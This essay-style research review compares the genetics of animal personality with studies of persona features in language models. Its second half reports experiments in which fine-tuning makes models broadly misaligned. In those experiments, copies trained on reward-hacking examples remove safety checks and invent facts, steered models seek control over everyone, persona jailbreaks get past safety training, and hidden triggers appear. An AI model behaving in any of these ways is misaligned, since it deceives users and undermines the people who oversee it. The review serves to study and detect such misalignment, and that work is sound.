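At SNP830, one position in the gene, great tits carry either of two DNA letters. One of them, T, was rarer in the slow line. A variant can become rare by chance in a small breeding line, so Fidler and colleagues also examined 91 birds taken as nestlings from a wild Dutch population. Birds without the T variant explored less there too. But the variant does not alter the receptor protein. It may only be a marker that birds tend to inherit together with another stretch of DNA that affects behaviour.

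Korsten, Mueller and colleagues (2010), in *Association between DRD4 gene polymorphism and personality variation in great tits*, repeated the test with free-living birds from four European populations. They found the link again in the original population, where SNP830 accounted for 4.5–5.8% of the variation in exploration, a large share for a single gene and a complex behaviour. Two of the other populations showed no apparent link, and the last showed only a tendency that could have been due to chance.

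If SNP830 is only a marker, it might accompany the causal variant in some populations and not in others. Mueller, Korsten and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Haplotype structure, adaptive history and associations with exploratory behaviour* by examining 98 variants in and around the gene in 595 birds. The patterns of joint inheritance near SNP830 were similar in all four populations, so they don't explain the uneven results. The gene was linked to exploration in two of the populations, but its variants seemed to act in different ways.

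Other findings are also mixed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology's press release *Great tits* (2010), more than 30 studies had linked *DRD4* to novelty seeking in humans, but the results varied widely between populations and several studies found no link. Edwards, Hajduk and colleagues (2015), in *No Association between Personality and Candidate Gene Polymorphisms*, found no link between personality and either *DRD4* or a serotonin gene in Seychelles warblers. Grunst, Grunst and colleagues (2021), in *Serotonin transporter (SERT) polymorphisms, personality and problem-solving in urban great tits*, tested many variants of the same serotonin gene against several behaviours, and only one link remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

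None of this is much reason to doubt that exploration is a trait. Four generations of breeding left the two lines almost 14 points apart on a 20-point scale, which is far better evidence of a genetic basis than any single variant has provided. Many genes probably contribute, most of them slightly, and which ones matter may depend on the population. Failing to find a gene is therefore weak evidence against a trait. Even when a search succeeds in one population, we can infer little from the result about ratings in another.

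### Lewontin: a variance share is local

The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised an objection that applies even to good heritability estimates. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), he compares two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask what share of the wall each man built. Genes and environment work together in the second way, so no one can say how much of an animal's boldness came from each.

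Geneticists get around this by asking about differences between individuals instead. Lewontin's complaint is that this changes the subject. The answer now depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common in the population, which is why he calls the method a "local analysis". A made-up example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose there are two equally common genotypes, whose boldness scores depend on upbringing as follows:

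| | Calm upbringing | Harsh upbringing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Genotype A | 6 | 2 |
| Genotype B | 4 | 4 |

If every animal has a calm upbringing, the A animals score 6 and the B animals score 4, so genes account for all of the variation. If half the animals of each genotype instead have a harsh upbringing, both genotypes average 4, and the share of variation due to average differences between genotypes drops to zero. The share drops because the mix of upbringings has changed, even though genes and upbringing still affect each animal in the same way.

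Lewontin calls a full table of this kind the norm of reaction, and he thinks researchers should be trying to find it. Shen and Feldman (2022) say in *Diversity and its causes* that his reasoning remains valid. The difference in heritability between mother-reared and nursery-reared chimpanzees is also consistent with his reasoning.

I think the best reply is that validating a rating requires less than Lewontin's opponents wanted from heritability.

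He mainly criticized the belief that a highly heritable trait is hard to change by changing the environment. High heritability doesn't imply this. The argument for ratings requires only that closer relatives have more similar scores in the population the raters scored. Heritability also has testable consequences. Prentice and colleagues note that it determines how faithfully parents pass on a selected trait, and so how fast the trait changes under selection. Selection produced such a change in the diverging lines of great tits.

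Even if the reply is right, a heritability estimate from zoo chimpanzees supports only ratings of zoo chimpanzees, and researchers would need a new estimate for wild ones. The made-up example gives another reason not to read too much into a low estimate, because with mixed upbringings, a perfectly accurate rating of boldness would have a heritability of zero.

### Turkheimer: nearly everything is heritable

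The psychologist Eric Turkheimer's first law of behaviour genetics is that all human behavioural traits are heritable. If that is even roughly true, and true of animals as well, heritability can't distinguish ratings that correspond to real traits from ratings that don't. The average of 0.26 across 209 estimates in animals suggests that some heritability is normal.

A meaningless score can easily pass the test. Suppose two questionnaire items, such as "playful" and "stubborn", have the same variance, each have a heritability of 0.25, and are uncorrelated both genetically and otherwise. Their average could be named "zest". Averaging halves both the additive genetic variance and the total variance, so the heritability of zest is also 0.25. Zest would be as heritable as many published traits, though no single attribute of the animals corresponds to it.

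How far a finding supports a rating depends on how much more likely the finding is if the rating is valid than if it is not:

$$\frac{P(\text{heritable} \mid \text{valid})}{P(\text{heritable} \mid \text{invalid})}$$

Turkheimer's law implies that this ratio is often close to 1, but it depends on how the rating might be invalid. Heritability is evidence against the possibility that scores reflect only noise or one keeper's prejudices. It doesn't help determine whether they reflect body size or an arbitrary mixture like zest.

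Researchers can use the same family data to test a more specific prediction about genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic differences that affect one score also affect another. If ratings of dominance are valid, they should have a strong genetic correlation with threat displays and with the number of submissive calls an animal receives, and a weaker one with behaviour that has little to do with dominance. There is no reason to expect this pattern from an arbitrary mixture of traits, but body size might produce it, so the analysis would have to include body size.

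Someone other than the raters would also have to record the behaviour. Weiss's comparison of Dominance and well-being in chimpanzees does not meet this requirement, because both scores were ratings.

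## How fine-tuning data raises a persona feature

The fine-tuning data that raises a feature is the easiest of the five senses of "origin" to study by experiment. Researchers can copy a finished model, fine-tune each copy on different examples and compare the results.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues, the training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, though its training examples contained nothing of the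 kind.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no broad misalignment. Insecure code therefore seemed to cause broad misalignment only when the answers also implied something about the assistant, such as a willingness to harm a user who trusts it.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data used as the control and found substantial misalignment when the test questions resembled the training prompts, for instance by including a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The educational framing seems to have limited when the misalignment appears without preventing it.

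### Wrong advice in eight more subjects

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether code was special. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. For example, one user reports nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The correct answer suggests a saline spray and a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily low dose of aspirin beforehand, even though aspirin thins the blood. The code data had only secure and insecure answers.

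Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. When someone asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and insecure code caused less than either. Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned, so the wrong answers must have caused the misalignment.

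The result did not depend on safety training, because a version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned. Nor did it depend on imitating wrong answers. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers, without showing it any to copy. This model also became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to characters such as "AntiGPT".

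A reward conveys far less information than 6,000 written answers. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that broad misalignment is easy to produce because the model can already represent it. They started their search inside GPT-4o from this idea.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o as it was after pretraining, before OpenAI had turned it into a chatbot. They then used it to compare the finished chatbot with its fine-tuned copies. For each of the 2.1 million features, they averaged the activation over the 44 evaluation prompts and calculated how much it had changed:

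$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ across all the word fragments in the prompts, excluding the standard instructions that precede a conversation. Wang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned copies, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They ranked the features by this average, so feature #10 has the tenth-largest increase.

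A feature can rise without affecting what the model says, for example if it tracks the layout of an answer. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. They selected the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tested each at 15 strengths to find the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features remained after these tests.

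Most of the ten features involve sarcasm or fiction. For instance, feature #89 is active in long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and #55 in sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Feature #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment.

### The case for calling feature #10 a toxic persona

The label "toxic persona" comes from several kinds of text that activate the feature. Wang and colleagues found that, on web pages, the feature was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account by the same team, includes examples such as captured German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd in a market square and a story character plotting to trap someone into marriage.

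In chat logs, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who ignores all rules, while others use a different pretext, such as historical research. To see whether the character mattered, the team compared 15,000 jailbreak prompts with 15,000 ordinary requests. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the feature more than a randomly chosen ordinary request 96% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen jailbreak without a persona 93% of the time. The second comparison is better evidence that the character matters, since both kinds of prompt try to get past the model's rules.

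Steering gives similar results. Turning the feature up makes the original GPT-4o respond like a comic-book villain. For example, its response to being offered a single wish is a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Turning the feature down makes the misaligned copies less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this removes nearly all the misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the copy trained on bad legal information.

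The label is only an interpretation. One of the web passages that most activate the feature is a news report about an annual award for sexist remarks, and the award's organisers disapprove of the remarks they quote. So the feature may represent nasty speech in general, including speech the writer condemns.

### Why training on bad advice strengthens it

Fine-tuning on example answers adjusts a model to make those answers more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model assigns the answers low probability.

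Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona without any fine-tuning and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Activating this feature alone is enough to make bad advice more probable, so training on bad advice can reduce the loss by strengthening the feature. The feature also affects answers about money and politics, so those answers change too. A similar calculation might help flag harmful datasets before anyone trains on them.

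Unlike a heritability estimate, this gives at least a plausible reason for a particular cause to have its effect.

### How much bad data it takes

The team mixed good and bad answers in different proportions while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the answers were bad for insecure code, and when 25% were bad for subtly wrong health advice. In both cases, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero, and it kept rising with the share of bad answers.

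The feature seems to give early warning of a change that the 44 prompts do not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues provide independent support for this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it on standard questions and on the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions and 22.3% of the Python versions. Even with 5% insecure code, it gave some misaligned answers to the Python versions.

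The trigger can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fishing. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A score of zero can therefore mean that the evaluators have not yet tried a prompt that contains the trigger.

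The feature may also move before the misalignment score because the two are measured differently. Activation is continuous, but the score counts only answers that the grader places in the top two of five grades, so a small shift in behaviour can raise activation and leave the score at zero. The point at which misalignment appears therefore depends partly on the cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports separate experiments in which moving the threshold from 50 to 90 changed the absolute misalignment rates but not the pattern of differences between models before and after fine-tuning. This makes the finding that bad data raises misalignment more secure than the figures of 25% and 75%.

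Other researchers have found that diluting the harmful data gives less protection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, with and without unrelated chat data. Adding the chat data reduced misalignment slightly for some topics but did not eliminate it for any.

### Reversing the change

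Training on good examples should lower a feature that bad examples have raised. Wang and colleagues took the copy of the model trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

The toxic persona feature fell along with the score, but in the copy retrained on health advice it did not return to its original level. On a broader set of tests, a few kinds of misalignment had not quite disappeared after 180 training steps, and that copy remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

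Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of repair can be incomplete. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code data. The raised feature in the health-trained copy may reflect the same effect, but the two teams trained different models, so the connection is a guess.

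### A model that scored zero

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success instead of doing the task. Programmers check code with small automatic tests, and a model can pass these by editing them, skipping them or writing the expected answers into its code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of this cheating, and another copy on coding examples without it.

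Both copies scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature rose more in the cheating copy than in the other. The increase in the cheating copy was smaller than in the copies trained on bad advice.

When the score is zero but the feature is raised, the feature may have picked up a real change that the score was too narrow to include, or it may respond to something other than malice. The researchers looked for subtler misconduct and found that the cheating copy more often claimed to have answers that required tools it did not have, invented facts about events after its training, and removed safety checks when these got in the way of a goal.

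That favours the first interpretation, and steering partly supports it. Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o increased the invented facts and the removal of safety checks, but not the false claims about tools. Another feature, active in conversations where one character deceives another, had a stronger effect on those claims.

### How strong the causal evidence is

The first strength of this design is that Wang and colleagues chose the data themselves. The copies trained on correct answers rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause, and in the mixtures, more bad data produces a larger increase in the feature.

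The feature also seems to be a mediator, a step through which the data affects the answers. Raising it without any bad data produces misaligned answers, and lowering it in a misaligned copy of the model removes many of them. The researchers can therefore change the data and the feature separately. Staes and colleagues could not change either rearing or methylation in their chimpanzees.

Features other than the toxic persona also mediate emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a search for the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is especially active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned copies of the model without making the answers incoherent. Many of the features that repair misaligned models when restored cause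 little misalignment when researchers suppress them in the original model. Training on bad advice apparently strengthens a bad persona and weakens the usual one, and correcting either change can help.

The search method may also have missed important features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that rise most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They studied a model trained on inaccurate health information, using pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompt, and selected features by estimating how much each had contributed to the misaligned answer. The estimate combines how active the feature was with how strongly changes in it would affect the answer's probability.

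This rule found more features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment. The strongest, called "provocative", is active in heated political argument. It was also the strongest at making a model endorse a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Surprisingly, one feature can increase both malice and flattery, which look like separate traits on a rating form.

### Was the perfect sorting built in?

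In the main experiment, the change in feature #10 separates the misaligned copies from the aligned ones without error. This is not strong evidence that the feature measures misalignment, because the researchers had selected the feature for rising in misaligned copies, using the same 44 prompts on which they scored misalignment. They then used it to sort a group of models that included those copies, which statisticians call circular selection.

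A search over many features can find some that perfectly separate misaligned models from aligned ones by chance. For example, suppose there are nine models of each kind and every feature changes at random. There are 48,620 ways to pick nine models out of 18, so a given feature has a 1 in 48,620 chance of rising more in all nine misaligned models than in any aligned one. Among 2.1 million features, about 43 would do so by luck.

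The real procedure left less room for luck. The ranking used only copies trained on obviously wrong advice or insecure code, so a feature's rank didn't depend on whether it rose after subtly wrong advice or stayed low after correct advice. Luck is also a poor explanation for the effects of steering. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach in four open-weight models and found that random features from the group with the largest shifts almost never caused misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) also found features of this type in a separate search.

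Wang and colleagues addressed this objection by repeating the ranking without the 44 prompts, using 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A list of the top 100 candidates would therefore have included all four even without the misalignment test.

This addresses the worry about the prompts, but the search used the same models and covered only the first step. To find out which of the 100 candidates affect behaviour, a researcher would still need a behaviour to measure. Two of the ten final features were not even in the top 1,000.

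Models that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. They include the cheating copy, the models trained on mixtures with subtly wrong health advice, and copies of GPT-4o trained on human-written answers. Some of these GPT-4o copies gave misaligned replies but also many garbled ones, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The feature evidently doesn't rise just because the misalignment score does, which is reassuring if the garbled replies were not real malice. But this also means the perfect sorting doesn't extend to every model with a raised score.

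In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) avoid circular selection from the start by using different prompts to choose and test model components. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, in three misaligned copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They used 50 prompts to choose the five heads in each copy that contributed most to a misalignment direction. On nine other prompts, they replaced those heads' outputs with what the original model would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

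| Training data | Misaligned answers, no heads replaced | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads did better than every random set. Because the replacement only restores the heads' original output, it also gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect passes through them, which is about two-fifths for medical advice and three-quarters for the other two. Steering can't give this estimate because it can push a feature well beyond the level that fine-tuning produces. Nine prompts is a small test, and attention heads are not persona features, but the same design would work for feature #10.

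### One score, several kinds of behaviour

The misaligned copies behaved differently depending on their training data, which a single misalignment score does not show. Wang and colleagues tested them on 179 prompts covering more kinds of behaviour. Copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Copies trained on subtly wrong data made fewer illegal suggestions and gave fewer absurd answers than those trained on obviously wrong data.

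The features also differ in their effects and in the data that activates them. Steering with the toxic persona feature produces more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features does produce errors. Obviously wrong training data tends to activate sarcasm features, and subtly wrong data tends to activate a feature for understatement. These activations partly match the copies' behaviour. Feature #55, which represents sarcasm in fiction, has the greatest effect on absurd answers when researchers steer with it, and it is more active in the copies that give more absurd answers.

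But no copy's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature. "Misalignment" may be a mixture of several traits, somewhat like the invented trait of zest, and the toxic persona would account for only part of the score. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features combine.

### A rearing experiment with identical copies

In some respects this is a better experiment than one that assigns young animals to different upbringings. The copies start out identical, and even cloned mollies are only nearly so. The grader is given only a question and an answer, so knowledge of how a copy was trained cannot bias its scores, whereas a keeper usually knows which chimpanzees grew up in a nursery. However, Wang and colleagues did not predict which features would rise. They named the toxic persona after finding it, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

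The experiment measures how much a particular change in the data affects a particular model, just as a rearing experiment measures how a particular upbringing affects a particular kind of animal. It doesn't estimate heritability, because copies of one model have no inherited differences and the experimenter decides how much their training data varies. If half the copies learn from secure code and half from insecure code, the data will explain nearly all the variation in their misalignment scores. If half instead learn from data with 5% insecure code and the rest from data with none, every copy will score zero and there will be no variation to explain, even though the toxic persona feature has risen in the copies that saw insecure code.

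## Where a persona feature was first learned

The data that makes a feature more active may not be the data that taught the model to represent it, just as someone who speaks French more often because of a new job may have learned the language elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona using an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations before any fine-tuning, so the model had probably learned to represent such characters from its pretraining text. This doesn't show when the model learned to do so or which texts were responsible.

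### Seventeen snapshots of OLMo-3

Timing is the easier of the two to study. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose 17 of the published snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest came after the model had processed 4.2 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and the last after 6.1 trillion. At each snapshot, they tried to compute trait directions for the evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters, then used each direction to steer that same snapshot.

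A model in pretraining only continues text and has not learned to follow instructions. The researchers therefore described a man called Alex as malicious in one version and kind in another, then had the model continue a sentence about him, such as one where he finds his neighbour's lost wallet.

Usable directions first appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining (about 13 billion tokens). By 21 billion tokens, the effect of steering was easy to see. Given a sentence about Alex's business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, while the model with the evil direction added wrote that he killed them.

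The evil direction reached its full effect almost at once, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that a trait appears sooner if it is common online and simple to express, and humour takes more skill with language than malice does.

Although 0.22% is early in training, the model has by then seen thirteen billion tokens, which is roughly 10 billion words, or 100,000 novels. The true onset could be even earlier. The method computes a direction from a snapshot's sentences about Alex, so it can't detect any representation of malice that exists before the snapshot can write sensible ones.

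Adding any large vector to a model's activations might make its text stranger, and a judge might score strange text as evil. To check this, the researchers steered with random directions of the same size, and with directions computed from the same continuations as the real ones but with the trait labels shuffled. Neither control had much effect, and the real directions changed the scores three to ten times as much. This shows that the directions carry information about the labelled traits, but similar traits could still overlap. The evil and impolite directions changed in parallel during pretraining, which suggests that the model represents the two traits in related ways.

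### How far the early direction resembles the final one

The researchers compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The earliest usable directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. This is still far above chance, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity very close to 0.

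Even so, the early directions could steer the finished chatbot, though later ones generally worked better. This may be because an early direction has a modest component along the final one, and the rest of it has little effect on the trait.

The final direction also depends on the kind of text used to compute it. For the evil character, Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed directions from dialogues in which Alex speaks and from short stories, as well as from descriptions. At the end of pretraining, the three directions all had similarities below 0.5 to one another. Yet each could make the other kinds of text more evil, and on average they raised the judge's score by between 10 and 13 points out of 100. A similarity of 0.3 across almost all of pretraining looks less dramatic given that different kinds of text produce such different directions at the same point in training.

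The content of the model's "evil" continuations also changed. The researchers sorted these continuations by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, such as harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. The sycophantic continuations failed to address a problematic view directly less and less often. A judge that gives the same evil score to an early and a late snapshot may therefore be scoring somewhat different behaviour. Someone who rates chimpanzees' aggression in infancy and again in adulthood has a similar problem if aggressive behaviour takes a different form at each age.

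### What later training changes

The developers of OLMo-3 fine-tuned it in three stages, using example answers, then preference pairs, then tasks with answers that a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the pretraining directions to the model after each stage. Training on example answers reduced only the effect of the impolite direction, probably because the examples were polite. Training on preference pairs made steering towards evil and sycophancy less effective, and the last stage had little further effect. The directions still worked on the finished model, so later training seems to have weakened the traits without removing them.

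The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its first public snapshot comes at 1.4% of pretraining, too late to test the 0.22% figure, but it already contained persona directions. Most of these also steered the finished Apertus chatbot. The evil direction was the exception, as versions from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect. The evidence that an early evil direction survives into the finished chatbot is therefore strong for OLMo-3 and weak for Apertus.

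### Finding similar features in four other models

None of this identifies the texts from which a model learned a trait. Vetter and colleagues looked for these texts with sparse autoencoders, starting from features that cause emergent misalignment. They used four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical answers and another on sound ones, and did the same for law and security. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on sound answers did so at most 0.42% of the time. The researchers then looked for features that were more active in the copy trained on harmful answers than in the one trained on sound answers. Wang and colleagues had compared their misaligned copies with the original chatbot. Using a copy trained on sound advice as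 the baseline removes changes that come just from training on medical text.

Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 features per model from the 200 that rose most in each subject, choosing those whose descriptions mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Of these 126 features, 25 caused coherent misalignment when the researchers used them to steer an aligned copy of the model. The strongest, in Gemma 3, is active when users ask for an uncensored or "evil" assistant. Turning it up produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning did.

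To test whether choosing features by their descriptions helped, the researchers also steered each model with 50 features picked at random from the same high-rising groups. For each feature, they took the highest misalignment rate at any steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. In the three models with reported results, these rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for those chosen by description. How much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered, so a rise alone is poor evidence that a feature matters.

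Turning features down could also repair the misaligned copies, but the feature that best caused misalignment was not always the one that best removed it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the strongest feature failed to repair the copies in every subject. Restoring several of the features that fine-tuning had weakened worked well. For example, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical copy of Llama from 23% to under 2%.

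### One million web documents

To find texts that might have taught the models these features, Vetter and colleagues sampled one million web pages, spread evenly across 24 topics, and ran them through each model. For each feature they studied, 23 of those that cause misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over the whole page and examined the top 1,000.

The top pages for some features tended to be descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites. For others, they tended to be about control and submission, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who present their violence as self-defence. The top pages for sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but no particular subject, and for some of these features no topic made up more than a tenth of the pages. A model may therefore learn part of a "bad" persona from text that isn't harmful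 and whose author may even be on the victim's side.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its features, using the same generic user prompt throughout. The feature rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 that rose most. If rises and falls were equally likely, 21 or more rises would be very rare. However, training a chatbot on any web pages might make it write less like an assistant, which could raise features for villains and sarcasm. A better baseline would be the rise after training on random pages.

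### Raising the feature without changing the behaviour

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such pages could make a model misaligned. For one feature in each of three models (Llama and the two Gemmas), they took the top 50,000 pages and had a model score them for quality and harmful content. For each page, they also generated a user question that it could plausibly answer. They kept the 1,000 best question-page pairs and used them in two ways.

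In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, advertisements and other clutter but preserved what the human author had written. In the other, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer. The researchers also built both kinds of dataset from random pages. These are the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples and the same training settings:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
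|---|---:|---:|
| Top-ranked pages, human wording | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random pages, human wording | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Top-ranked pages, synthetic pairs | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Random pages, synthetic pairs | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human-written pages made all three models incoherent far more often than misaligned. The synthetic pairs caused misalignment while leaving most answers coherent. Pairs based on pages that activated the Gemma 3 feature also caused misalignment in another model, Gemma 2, which gave misaligned answers up to 10.83% of the time.

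Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may tie a persona the model already has to the role of the assistant, without teaching it a new one. A web page about a villain describes somebody else, but in a question-and-answer pair the assistant itself replies in the villain's manner, so training on the pair makes that manner part of how the assistant answers. This would explain why a page can activate a feature strongly without changing the chatbot's behaviour.

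The experiment doesn't establish this, because the synthetic pairs differ from the pages in two ways. They are in a format suited to a chatbot, and a language model wrote them. Perhaps machine-written text is more effective for training. Training on pairs with the same content but written by people would help separate the explanations.

The topic of the pages also seems to matter, since pairs from top-ranked pages caused more misalignment than pairs from random ones. Across both Gemma models and two training settings, 50 of 960 answers were misaligned after training on pairs from top-ranked pages, compared with 45 of 1,920 after training on pairs from random pages. The odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with top-ranked pages (pooled odds ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51).

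That interval is too narrow, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. The answers are not independent, because each model gave 30 answers to each of only eight questions, and the researchers fine-tuned each model only once per setting. The comparison is also uneven, because the top-ranked pages went through a selection that took harmful content into account, while the random set included all 1,100 pages the researchers sampled. Part of the difference may therefore come from choosing harmful pages, which doesn't require a persona feature.

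### From association to intervention

Even a perfect ranking would identify only the pages that activate a feature now, not the pages the model learned it from. Similarly, recording where the French speaker uses the language most would lead us to their office rather than their school. The pages were also a stand-in for the real training data, which the developers of these four models have not published. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Repeating the study with OLMo-3, whose developers published the collection that the million pages came from, would largely solve the second problem.

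The *DRD4* variant linked to exploratory behavior in some great tits may only be a marker for the stretch of DNA that affects this behavior. Similarly, a page full of villains may only resemble the texts from which a language model learned a persona feature. Changing the suspected cause would settle either question. Geneticists would alter the gene in some animals and not in others. For a language model, researchers would remove the suspected pages, repeat the pretraining and see whether the feature still forms.

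Vetter and colleagues could not afford that experiment, but others have changed pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered it to build safeguards into open-weight models that are hard to remove by tampering. Li and colleagues (2026) added curated documents about aligned behaviour in mid-training, a shorter stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The work most relevant to traits concerns text about AI.

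### Removing and adding stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) examined whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One, from the *Deep Ignorance* project, was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining ones.

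The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic text. One model's extra documents showed AI systems choosing a harmful action, and the other's showed them choosing a good one. The documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some questions were drawn from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. Others were drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

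| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. Filtering helped in both sets, but the filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with the frightening stories, so it's unclear which of the two mattered.

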